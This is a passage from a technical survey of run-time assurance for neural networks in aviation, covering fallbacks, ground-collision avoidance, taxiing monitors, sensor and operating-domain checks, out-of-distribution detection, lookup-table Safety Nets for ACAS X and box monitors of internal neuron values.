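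The shared part may be software, such as the ordinary code that usually crops, scales and normalises camera images before they reach the network. Fenn and colleagues show that giving the monitor the same prepared images undermines the division of levels. If the preparation stays at DAL C, the DAL A monitor depends on DAL C software, and raising the preparation to DAL A increases the cost. One solution is to put only the safety-critical checks on the raw data into a separate DAL A component and leave the rest of the preparation at the lower level.

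A network and its monitor can share an assumption even when they run different software on separate computers and read separate sensors. For example, the network may be trained on one airport's runway markings while the monitor uses a map of the same markings. If the airport repaints the markings in a different position, both will give the same wrong centreline.

Fenn and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues (2020) think a monitor should build its own model of the surroundings from the same inputs as the main perception system, because the main system will surely have better resources. A monitor with a poor separate sensor might miss hazards that the main camera records clearly, but a monitor that shares the camera cannot protect against faults in it. A reasonable compromise is to have one monitor use the main camera and another use a different physical measurement, such as a radio signal.

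### What makes a fallback adequate

The fallback has to work from every state in which the monitor might select it. F3269 expresses this through coverage:

covered states = (states where at least one fallback works) ∩ (states where at least one monitor works)

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. Suppose an aircraft's monitor works throughout a landing, but its go-around fallback works only at 20 metres or more above the runway and its braking fallback only after touchdown. The covered states then form two separate regions, with a gap between 20 metres and the ground where the monitor can raise an alarm but neither fallback works. At a descent rate of 3 metres per second, this gap lasts nearly seven seconds. The standard prohibits using the RTA system outside its coverage, so the designer must add a fallback for the gap or keep the network out of it.

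A state includes descent rate, airspeed, bank angle and any engine failure, as well as height. For example, the same go-around from 20 metres might succeed at a descent rate of 3 metres per second and fail at 8 metres per second. The formula also leaves out time, so it shows that a monitor and a fallback both exist for a given state, but not that the alarm comes early enough. F3269 therefore separately requires the designer to account for every delay from the sensor to the completed recovery.

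A fallback must use only trusted data, which is a particular problem for networks that estimate something. If a landing network misplaces the runway, the fallback needs a separate, trusted way to locate it, but an aircraft that had an equally good one would hardly need the network. The practical solution is usually a fallback that does less. A go-around, for instance, needs a safe direction and enough engine power, but not the precise position of the centreline.

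How limited the fallback can be depends on the operation. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of unmanned cargo flights over unpopulated areas. If the aircraft violates its geofence, the system ends the flight to keep the aircraft from flying over people. A passenger aircraft could not use that fallback.

The designer must also consider how often the monitor will trigger the fallback. Suppose each use of the fallback carries a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. The fallback then adds one accident per 10 million flight hours if the monitor triggers every 10 hours, but one per billion if it triggers every 1,000 hours. ASTM therefore advises designers not to use RTA as a substitute for a well-designed complex function.

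A system with several fallbacks needs a way to rank them. One monitor might detect rising ground and recommend a climb while another detects traffic above and recommends a descent. F3269 requires an arbitrator that chooses one response, and suggests the lowest risk as a possible criterion. In this example, that criterion might favour a shallow climbing turn, if one is available. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on this problem, and companies are already working on systems in which it arises. Logan (2025) describes an internal project at Shield AI to develop RTA with multiple monitors for its Hivemind autonomy software. The system is meant to comply with F3269-21, but that does not yet show that it works.

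Transferring control from the network to the fallback can upset the aircraft. If the network is holding the elevator 4 degrees up and the fallback starts from zero, the sudden change will pitch the nose down. The standard requires the designer to prevent such disturbances and to have the fallback's output ready the moment it is selected. One solution is to keep the fallback running in the background and start it from the current elevator position.

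The monitor may later return control to the network, but it should use a different threshold from the one that triggered the switch. Suppose the monitor triggers 100 metres from a geofence and returns control as soon as the aircraft is farther away than that. A network with a persistent fault will turn back towards the fence, and control will pass back and forth every few seconds. ASTM calls this chattering. Requiring the aircraft to be 200 metres away for ten seconds would slow the cycle but would not fix the fault. After repeated triggers, it may be safer to keep the network disconnected for the rest of the flight, and ASTM accepts in its standard that returning control is sometimes undesirable.

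### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has fielded a system with this structure, automatic ground-collision avoidance, on its F-16 fighters. It prevents a pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and ASTM uses it as an example of RTA in which the pilot is the complex function. Even a licensed pilot may occasionally be disoriented or unconscious.

The system leaves the pilot in control until impact with the ground is imminent. An autopilot then takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control when the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes software that predicts the possible escape paths and the future threat, determines whether the aircraft needs to evade, carries out the evasion and notifies the pilot. Predicting the escape paths matters because an aircraft flying low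 towards a ridge may be in no danger as long as it can still climb over.

Waiting until impact is imminent also prevents nuisance interventions. Military pilots fly low over terrain on purpose, and a system that pulled up at every low pass would make such flying impossible. Hobbs and colleagues cite a second rule from the system's requirements, "do no harm", under which the automatic recovery must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.

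These rules conflict because a gentler recovery needs more height and so must start earlier, while avoiding nuisance interventions requires starting later. The system is practical only because there is usually a moment when a recovery is necessary and can still be gentle enough to be safe.

Its record supports RTA more strongly than a laboratory demonstration could. Skoog traces the research from F-16 test aircraft in the 1980s to small unmanned and general aviation aircraft, and ASTM also reports adaptations for large unmanned aircraft. In principle, a neural network could replace the pilot without any change to the monitor, because the monitor checks the aircraft's path regardless of how the pilot chose it.

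Ground collision, however, is unusually easy to guard against, because the ground does not move, software can compare a map of it with the aircraft's position, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Fenn and colleagues call the evidence that RTA works well in aviation compelling, but they still list the unsolved problems described above for learned functions. Ground-collision avoidance is therefore good evidence for monitoring a network's commands near terrain, but much weaker evidence for monitoring its perception.

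NASA has tested the same separation on unmanned aircraft for use in cities. Ancel et al. (2024) describe flight tests in which the monitoring software ran independently of an unassured autopilot. The software assessed risk in flight, and either the system or a pilot could start a contingency manoeuvre.

### A taxiing network with four monitors

Darren Cofer and his colleagues at Collins Aerospace applied RTA to perception. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network estimated the position of a runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and a controller steered by the estimate. The system had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily. Assured Autonomy, a research website that covers the project, identifies the platform as Boeing's Deep Taxi.

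Three monitors calculated the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline without using the network:

- **Satellite navigation (GPS).** This monitor added up the measured velocity over time and was the preferred source.
- **Conventional computer vision.** This monitor found the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. It took over when GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrected the GPS monitor's position.
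- **Inertial sensors.** This monitor added up measured accelerations when both other sources were unavailable, starting from their best recent estimate.

A fourth monitor checked whether the current image resembled the network's training data. It was meant to help the system recover after an intervention. If the other monitors had slowed or stopped the aircraft, a familiar image was a reason to let the network continue.

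A selector continually chose the monitor with the most reliable estimate. A contingency manager then used this estimate to predict the aircraft's future position and issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down is a useful intermediate step because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. An aircraft braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but only about 6 metres from half that speed. Slowing down may also give the network's estimate time to improve.

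To create errors, Cofer's team trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team also generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the software met them.

These results show that the arrangement can contain one realistic kind of fault, but not how reliably, because Cofer does not report the number of runs, missed detections or unnecessary stops. The proof covers the logic that acts on the position estimates, but not the accuracy of those estimates.

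The monitors are also not fully independent. A velocity error of 0.1 metres per second shifts the GPS monitor's position estimate by 6 metres in a minute, so the monitor needs corrections from computer vision. But if the vision software misidentifies the runway's edge line as its centreline, the correction transfers that error to the GPS monitor. The inertial monitor may start from the same wrong position, in which case all three sources would agree despite the error. Checking each correction against an airport map or a second radio source before accepting it would reduce this risk.

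The fallback was the easiest part, because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop. An aircraft in the air cannot, so when Cofer's team planned to apply the architecture to a collision-avoidance network, they included a conventional avoidance function that could take over the manoeuvre. Cofer (2023) reports that the team again used a deliberately defective network. Cofer raised the central doubt in 2020, when he asked whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

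### When the arrangement itself goes wrong

An RTA system can cause harm even if the network behaves well. Hobbs and colleagues examined this possibility for "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test of their wingman. The wingman would be either the X-62 VISTA (the F-16 test bed mentioned in the first section) or a specially equipped Learjet.

The design has three layers of protection. The network sends its commands to a filter, which prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence. A separate monitor checks limits such as those on airspeed, roll rate and airframe load, and transfers control to a safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds one. The safety pilot can also take control at any time. A control selector passes either the filtered command or the pilot's command to the aircraft.

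Hobbs and colleagues asked what would happen if each signal between these parts was wrong, missing, early or late. The table gives some of their findings.

| Fault | Possible cause | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intervention | The reported position of the lead aircraft is wrong | The filter checks inputs against recent values and the aircraft's limits, and alerts the pilot to any unreasonable one |
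| Wrong intervention | The filter sends speed in feet per second, but the selector expects knots | Both use the same units and data format |
| Late intervention | The filter's calculation overruns its time slot | The filter finishes within a portion of the slot |
| Late intervention | The filter and selector are out of step | Both use the same clock |
| Missing intervention | The connection to the selector fails | The selector alerts the pilot and switches to the pilot's command |
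| Missing intervention | No safe command exists | The filter alerts the pilot |
| Stale data | The network stops sending commands | The filter uses the last command or, if there was none, assumes that the current manoeuvre continues |
| Stale data | Parts of the lead aircraft's position report come from different moments | The lead aircraft samples them all at the same time |

Small faults can matter at close range. If the wingman is closing at 100 feet per second, an intervention half a second late lets it get 50 feet closer, which is the entire gap that Hobbs and colleagues recommend between its nose and the lead aircraft's tail. The mix-up of units is just as serious, because a selector that reads a command of 300 feet per second as knots turns it into about 506 feet per second.

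A weakness of filtering is that the filter needs a command to modify, so it must reuse the network's last command if the network stops producing them. If the network stopped during a turn towards the lead aircraft, the filter would continue that turn until a safety constraint required it to change the command. A switch could select the fallback when the commands stopped.

Protective layers can also interfere with one another. If the filter orders a sharp turn to avoid a collision and the turn exceeds the roll-rate limit, the second monitor will disconnect the filter in the middle of the manoeuvre and hand control to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to work within the second monitor's limits, but they leave open how large a buffer the two need. Sensor noise near a limit can cause an unnecessary transfer too, so they want the network trained to stay away from the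 limits.

Some hazards fall outside every automatic check. For example, the filter has no information about the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft and might steer the wingman into it while avoiding a collision. The safety pilot has to watch for this. Another hazard arises if someone switches the filter back on when the wingman is already too close to the lead aircraft or outside the geofence. The filter cannot prevent a violation that has already happened, so the cockpit interface must warn the crew before they reactivate the filter.

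Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early research, and nobody had tested them in flight when they wrote. The list is still valuable because it covers failures that a designer focused only on the network would miss. It also relies heavily on the safety pilot, who receives most of the alerts, serves as the last fallback and can check the instruments by looking out of the window. An aircraft without a pilot on board would need a trusted automatic function for each of these tasks, and its designers would have to repeat the analysis for each one.

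## Checking the data before the network uses it

A monitor can act earliest by checking the incoming data before the network uses it. The software first confirms that the sensors are working. It then compares the flight with the conditions the developers designed the network for, and finally looks for inputs unlike the training data. Each check relies on the ones before it. For example, a rule about the distance to the runway is useless if the position data is wrong.

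### Checking the sensors

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives an input's range and how often it arrives as examples of what a monitor can observe. Designers usually combine several such checks because each misses faults that another can catch.

| Check | Fault it catches | Fault that slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A pitch angle of 200 degrees | A pitch angle of 5 degrees when the true angle is 1 degree |
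| Rate of change | An altitude that jumps 300 metres in a tenth of a second | An altitude that drifts by a metre every few seconds |
| Staleness | A position that is two seconds old | An old position with a new time stamp |
| Frozen data | A camera that keeps sending the same image | A camera whose images all arrive a second late |
| Disagreement between sources | Two positions that are 500 metres apart | A fault that shifts both positions equally |

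Frozen images are dangerous because each one looks normal. On an approach at 70 metres per second, a camera frozen for three seconds shows the runway as it looked from 210 metres farther back. If the camera's software puts the current time on every copy, the staleness check accepts them all.

Comparing consecutive images is a better way to detect a frozen camera. Electronic noise makes two images from a working camera differ in at least a few pixels, even when the aircraft is parked, so an exact match suggests that the camera has frozen. The comparison has to use the original images, because shrinking them can remove the noise and make two different images identical.

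The designer must decide how much disagreement between sources to allow. In collision avoidance, for example, many aircraft broadcast their own position through a system called ADS-B. The broadcasts are precise, but a transmitter can be faulty and an attacker can fake a signal. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a monitor that compares each broadcast with active surveillance, in which an aircraft interrogates another's transponder and measures the reply. The limits on disagreement come from DO-365B, a performance standard for detect-and-avoid systems.

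The two sources must agree on distance to within 0.25 nautical miles (463 metres) and on altitude to within 200 feet. For aircraft more than a nautical mile away, they must also agree on direction to within 45 degrees. The measurements may be at most 250 milliseconds apart, and the monitor must repeat the validation every ten seconds.

These limits may seem loose, but two working sources can differ by almost that much. The standard allows for an error of 185 metres in each aircraft's position, 69 metres in the measured distance, 77 and 185 metres from delays, and 145 metres from other processing. It combines them as follows:

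√(185² + 185² + 69² + 77² + 185² + 145²) ≈ 367 metres

This formula assumes that the errors are independent. If they were all in the same direction, they would add up to 846 metres, and the monitor would reject a correct broadcast. The limits also leave room for missed detections. A fake position 400 metres from the true one could pass, and two aircraft closing at 600 knots cover about 3 kilometres between validations.

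A function can remain partly available when a check fails. Under the policy that Torens and colleagues cite, the system can use a broadcast that the monitor has not validated to give the pilot a cautionary suggestion, but not to issue a warning or start an automatic manoeuvre. If the other aircraft does not report its altitude, the system can still recommend a turn.

Simple rules also need to be checked. The same paper illustrates its monitoring language with a code excerpt in which the rule for bearing errors returns "true" when the error is above the limit, but the alarm goes off when the rule returns "false". As printed, the monitor would raise an alarm for small errors and ignore large ones. A reviewer can find this mistake by reading a few lines.

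### Turning an operating domain into rules

Even when the sensors work, the network can be operating outside its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions that a machine-learning component must be able to handle. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system, and developers have to derive the ODD from that larger domain.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a domain in a table. Each row lists a condition, whether the domain includes or excludes it, and the permitted values. For the component's domain, the table also lists the expected distribution of the data and the sensor that supplies it. The designer can turn a row with a permitted range and a sensor directly into a test, and can see from a missing sensor that the monitor cannot check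 that condition directly.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a vision-based landing network that finds the runway in a camera image. The network's domain includes a "generic landing approach cone", which limits the aircraft's position and orientation.

| Parameter | Permitted range | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
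| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Satellite navigation |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | Satellite navigation |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Satellite navigation |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Inertial sensors |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Inertial sensors |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | Inertial sensors |

Satellite navigation provides latitude, longitude and altitude, so the software needs a runway database to convert them. It calculates the distance to the runway along the extended centreline (*x*), the sideways distance from that line (*y*) and the height above the runway (*h*). If all three start from the same point on the runway, the position tests are:

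- 0.08 nautical miles ≤ *x* ≤ 3 nautical miles
- *x* tan 2.2° ≤ *h* ≤ *x* tan 3.8°
- |*y*| ≤ *x* tan 4°

At 2 nautical miles, the aircraft must be between 142 and 246 metres high and within 259 metres of the extended centreline. An aircraft at a height of 260 metres is too high, so the monitor rejects even a clear image.

The cone narrows towards the runway. At its near end, 148 metres away, the permitted heights span only about 4 metres. An altitude error of just over 2 metres would make an aircraft on a perfect 3-degree path appear outside the cone. The position source therefore has to be more accurate as the aircraft descends, or the check will produce false alarms just before landing.

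The domain also has four conditions that go beyond these ranges, and each is harder to check.

| Condition | Possible test | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| The runway has distinctive markings | Look it up in an airport database | Snow or rubber covers the markings |
| The aircraft is in the cone of only one runway | Repeat the cone test for every nearby runway | The database lacks a new runway |
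| The whole runway is visible | Use position, attitude and camera geometry to predict whether it fits in the image | A cloud or another aircraft hides part of it |
| It is clear daylight, without fog or rain | Check the time, the sun's position and the airport weather report | Fog forms after the report |

The single-runway condition shows why designers should work through the geometry. Suppose two parallel runways are 400 metres apart and start level with each other. An aircraft midway between their extended centrelines is inside both cones until it is about 1.5 nautical miles away. The rules would therefore reject its images for the first half of the approach, even though it might be lined up well enough to land on either runway.

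Weather and lighting are the largest gap in these checks. Dario and colleagues' monitor checks only the cone, because their dataset has no information about either. Aircraft in service would have a similar problem, since few carry an instrument that measures the fog between the camera and the runway. Werner and colleagues note that some conditions, such as the weather in an image, can only be inferred. Developers must still collect images in all the weather that the domain includes, even if the monitor cannot directly confirm those conditions in flight.

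### What the rules leave out

An aircraft can satisfy every rule and still present the network with an unfamiliar situation, because the rules test each parameter separately, whereas a network learns from combinations. Dividing the range of each of the six cone parameters into ten equal parts gives a million combinations. After removing images outside the cone and setting some aside for validation, Dario and colleagues had 6,410 training images, so at least 99 per cent of the combinations had no image. A network can often fill such gaps by generalising, but satisfying the rules is not evidence that it will.

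The training data may not match the domain. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the original training set, about 64 per cent, were inside the cone. Developers therefore need to apply the same rules to the training data before using those rules in flight.

Rules also specify little about how often each condition should occur. A measured average error applies to flights that resemble the test data. If the test data contained mostly small roll angles, the network's errors may be much larger than that average when an aircraft spends a gusty approach near 10 degrees of roll, even though the aircraft stays within its limits.

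Developers can train a monitor when they cannot write an adequate rule. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to learn monitors that predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its domain. Such a monitor could warn earlier than a fixed limit, but, like the network, it depends on training data.

*Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023), from the German Aerospace Center, reports flight tests which indicate that domain monitoring can support both performance and safety. This is encouraging for conditions a sensor can measure, but it does not solve the problem of fog.

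### Detecting unfamiliar images

The next check examines the image itself for conditions that no sensor reports. It looks for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike those the network was trained on.

Checking an image before the network uses it is difficult because there are so many possible images. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and real photographs make up a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, discusses reducing each image to a few numbers and comparing those with the training data. Unusual numbers mean that the image is unusual, but an unusual image can also produce normal numbers. Such a test provides statistical evidence rather than a definite answer.

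Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, developed a simple method of this kind, which Dario and colleagues adapted for runway images. The first three steps take place before flight:

1. Compute four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount.
2. Fit a beta distribution to the values of each property.
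3. Choose a small percentage, such as 1 per cent, and use it to set limits that exclude the most extreme values.
4. In flight, compute the same four properties of each new image.
5. Reject the image if any property is outside its limits.

Saturation measures how strong the colours are, and edge amount measures how much of the image consists of sharp changes in brightness. Entropy measures how varied the pixels are. For a greyscale image it is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of pixels with grey level *i*. An image with a single shade of grey has an entropy of 0, and one that uses 256 shades equally has an entropy of 8.

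A beta distribution describes values between 0 and 1. Its height at a value *x* is proportional to *x*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *x*)ᵇ⁻¹, and fitting it means choosing *a* and *b* to match the data. Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 1 per cent of the fitted distribution lies below 0.38 and about 1 per cent above 0.62, so the monitor uses these values as its limits. If glare raises the brightness of a new image to 0.71, the monitor rejects it, and an engineer can see that the brightness was above the upper limit.

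The limits will cause some false alarms. If the limits on each property exclude the lowest and highest 1 per cent of values, they reject 2 per cent of ordinary images. With four independent properties, 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8 per cent, of ordinary images would fail at least one check. At ten images a second, that is almost one rejection per second on average, so a single rejected image should not be enough to abandon a landing.

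The method has two main weaknesses. Because it tests each property separately, it can miss an unusual combination of common values, such as a fairly bright image with fairly few edges. It can also miss something small, because it measures the whole image. Cima and colleagues show a photograph in which a helicopter occupies one pixel out of 12 million. They suggest also measuring separate parts of the image, which would help with a patch of glare but not with a single pixel.

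### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to recreate the image from that list. During training, the developer adjusts its weights to minimise the difference between the original and the copy. The autoencoder learns to reproduce features that are common in the training images, so a poor copy suggests that the new image is unfamiliar. A typical measure of the difference is the average squared error over all pixels:

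error = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

Here *n* is the number of pixels, and *xᵢ* and *x̂ᵢ* are the values of pixel *i* in the original image and the copy. The monitor rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold.

This method can respond to shapes and arrangements that barely change brightness and the other simple properties. For example, a truck on the runway may have little effect on average brightness, but an autoencoder trained on images without trucks may reconstruct it poorly.

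Averaging the reconstruction error over the whole image can hide a small object. If a truck occupies 40 by 40 pixels of a 512 by 512 image, it covers about 0.6 per cent of the area. An error there of twenty times the usual level raises the average by less than 12 per cent, which may be within the normal variation between images. An autoencoder also sometimes copies an unfamiliar image well, particularly if the image is simple, and the error then stays low.

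An autoencoder is a trained network, so it needs assurance too. Cofer's taxiing system used an autoencoder to check images, but his team did not rely on it for safety.

Cima and colleagues want familiarity checks to have a more important role. They argue that a network's measured performance applies only if the flight data come from the same distribution as the test data, so checking this assumption is essential. They therefore want the network and its out-of-distribution (OOD) detector together to have a high assurance level. This makes choosing a detector difficult, because the image-property method is simple enough to verify but misses a lot, while an autoencoder can detect more but is much harder to verify.

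### Changes of appearance and changes of content

The two methods differ most clearly in the kind of change they can detect. A covariate shift changes how a scene looks but not what it contains, as when dusk falls over a familiar runway. A semantic shift introduces something new, such as construction equipment on the runway.

| Change | Type | Image properties | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk makes the image darker | Appearance | Usually detect it | Often detects it |
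| The lens goes out of focus | Appearance | Detect it if the edge amount falls far enough | May miss it, because a blurred image is easy to copy |
| A large aircraft blocks the runway | Content | Detect it only if colours or edges change enough | Often detects it |
| A painted cross marks a closed runway | Content | Usually miss it | May miss it if the cross is small |

These are likely outcomes, not measured results. The actual performance depends on the training images and the thresholds.

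Some changes are too gradual for either method to detect in a single image. If dirt builds up on the lens, every image may stay within the limits while the average moves towards one of them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes a technique that compares the whole distribution of recent data with the distribution seen during training. It can detect this drift only after collecting enough images, so it is better suited to scheduling maintenance than to protecting a landing in progress.

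### Why an unfamiliar input may be harmless

All these methods measure whether an image is unfamiliar, but safety depends on whether the network will be wrong. An input is out-of-model-scope (OMS) for a particular network if that network gives a wrong answer on it. An OOD input may not be OMS, because networks can often generalise. For example, a network trained on grey runways may still give correct answers on a slightly brown one.

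In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, the images that the image-property check rejected were often not the ones the network got wrong. The check rejected nearly every image with mild added noise, although the network was right on about two-thirds of them, and it missed most of the images on which mild frosted blur caused an error. Noise greatly changes properties such as edge amount, whereas this blur affected the network more than it affected the four properties.

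A network can also be wrong about an ordinary-looking image. Retraining can make the limits a worse guide to the network's errors, because the new version may make different errors while the training images, and therefore the limits, stay the same.

Rejecting an unfamiliar input is a precaution that helps only if the aircraft has other guidance. Detectors that use the network's internal values address its errors more directly, but the network has to process the image first.

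### When developers can test every input

If developers can list every possible input and test the network on each one, they can identify the dangerous inputs directly and don't have to judge danger by how unfamiliar an input is. This is possible for some collision-avoidance systems because they use a few measurements instead of an image.

ACAS X, a new generation of collision-avoidance system, uses tables that score each possible instruction according to the positions and movements of two aircraft. The system chooses the instruction with the highest score. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in a compressed form. The networks make occasional errors, and a wrong instruction could turn one aircraft towards the other.

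Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, correct these errors with a second, much smaller lookup table. Before flight, the developer runs the network on every input in the original table and compares the results. Whenever the network gives the wrong instruction, the developer stores that input and the correct instruction in the second table. In flight, the software searches the second table first and uses the network only if the input is not there.

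The network and the lookup table together form a Safety Net. Unlike the other input checks, the Safety Net does not have to reject an input, because it already contains the right answer.

This also changes how developers train the network. They normally keep test data separate to measure how well the network generalises. Here they train on every input, because the aim is to memorise the table. A poor network is still safe, but it needs a larger lookup table.

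Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. One recommends turns and the other recommends climbs or descents.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Inputs the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
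| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

These percentages work out to about 7,500 corrections in the horizontal lookup tables and about 810,000 in the vertical ones. Both systems would fit in the memory of current flight computers. They also run far faster than the required once per second, though Christensen and colleagues measured the times on a powerful workstation, not on aircraft hardware.

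The guarantee of correct answers applies only to the exact inputs in the original table. Real measurements fall between those inputs, so the software rounds each one to the nearest listed value. The horizontal table lists bearings 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the other aircraft's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 feet, that shifts its position sideways by about 1,650 feet. The best instruction for the rounded position may therefore not be the best one for the aircraft's real position.

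In 2021, Damour and colleagues developed an earlier Safety Net that provides a stronger guarantee over a narrower range. They used mathematical proof to check the network throughout the continuous regions between the listed values, but only for fixed speeds and the case where the aircraft are already at their closest point.

Size is another limitation. The simplified horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full vertical system would have about 130 million inputs per network, roughly 32 times as many as their current version. At the same error rate, its lookup tables would need about 7 gigabytes. They expect more compact storage to shrink the current version to about 20 MiB, but the full system would still need about 640 MiB, more than the 512 megabytes available.

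Even a perfect Safety Net depends on the accuracy of its inputs and of the original table. If a faulty broadcast puts the other aircraft on the wrong side, the Safety Net will return the correct instruction for that false position, so the sensor checks are still necessary. If the original table recommends a dangerous turn, the Safety Net will recommend the same turn.

Developers cannot use this method for cameras. Even the runway alignment system described earlier, which takes 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images, has 256¹²⁸, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible inputs if each pixel has 256 shades. No computer could test them all, so a monitor for a vision network will leave some uncertainty about which images will cause errors.

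## Checking the network's own behaviour

An input check uses only the image to predict whether the network is likely to go wrong. Once the network has processed the image, a monitor can also examine the output and the values its internal neurons produced. This check comes later, but it can still discard a wrong output before the controller uses it.

### Wrong answers instead of strange inputs

These checks look for out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, the ones this particular network gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a network's scope as every input for which its answer is correct:

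scope = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's answer to the input *x*, and Ω(*x*) is the true answer. A perfect monitor would accept every input inside the scope and reject all others. Nobody knows the true answer in flight, so a real monitor must rely on signs that usually accompany errors. Developers know the true answers for their test images, so they can count how many errors a monitor catches.

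Guérin and colleagues showed why detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on 27 collections of unfamiliar images, with two network designs. Some collections showed kinds of object that the network had never learned to name, so all its answers to them were wrong and the detector caught all of those errors. But it missed the network's errors on familiar images, which made up more than 7 per cent of all errors in at least half of the tests on these collections. The percentages come from standard research images and don't carry over to runways, but a network that looks at runways can also make errors on familiar images, and an OOD detector would miss them too.

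Unlike a label, a predicted position can only be judged right or wrong against a tolerance. In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues counted a predicted box around the runway as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.7 of the total area the two boxes covered. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 20 high. A predicted box of the same size that is 10 pixels too far right scores 90/110, or 0.82, and is correct. One that is 5 pixels too high scores 15/25, or 0.6, and is wrong. The tolerance determines which errors the monitor has to catch, so it should be based on how far off course the aircraft can safely be.

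### Boxes around the internal values

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, introduced a simple way to describe a network's normal behaviour. Before flight, the developer builds the monitor in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the values of the neurons in a layer near the output.
2. Keep only the records for which the network's answer was correct.
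3. For each possible answer, group similar records together.
4. For each group, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box.

In flight, the monitor compares the neurons' values with the boxes for the answer the network has just given. If the values fit inside at least one of these boxes, the monitor accepts the answer. The paper includes a small example with two neurons and two possible answers, here called A and B.

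| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box for answer A | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| Box for answer B | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

If a new image produces the values 0.45 and 0.49 and the network outputs A, the monitor accepts the output. It rejects any output for the values 0.20 and 0.40, because they are in neither box. It also rejects the output A for the values 0.02 and 0.30, because those values are typical of B.

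The method needs little memory or computing time. A box for a layer of 40 neurons consists of 80 numbers, regardless of the number of training images. On a laptop, the monitor took less than a millisecond per image, even when it checked several layers.

The second step matters because training images that the network gets wrong can enlarge a box. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues examined was wrong on 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these produced unusual internal values. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that the monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while about 68 per cent of its rejections were justified either way. This small improvement requires no extra computation in flight.

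A box can still accept combinations that never occurred in training. In the example, the lowest value of neuron 1 occurred with the lowest value of neuron 2, but the box for A also accepts the lowest value of neuron 1 with the highest value of neuron 2. Smaller groups give tighter boxes but more false alarms. However the groups are chosen, the monitor misses a wrong answer that comes with typical neuron values, for example if a taxiway activates the same neurons as a runway.

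The original monitor also gives only a yes or a no. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count how many values fall outside the best-fitting box. An image outside one limit scores 1 and an image outside forty scores 40, so the designer can choose how much deviation to allow. Other methods measure the distance from the average training values, which assumes that those values form a regular cloud, or from the nearest training examples, which requires storing and searching a large set of records.

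Dario and colleagues tested a box monitor on their runway detector. The detector was wrong on about 20 per cent of the ordinary test images. The monitor caught one in five of these errors, but also rejected about 8 per cent of the images that the detector got right. On images with the heaviest added noise, the detector was wrong 82 per cent of the time and the monitor caught only 6 per cent of the errors. Noise disturbs the same internal values that the monitor relies on, which is a good reason to check the image first.

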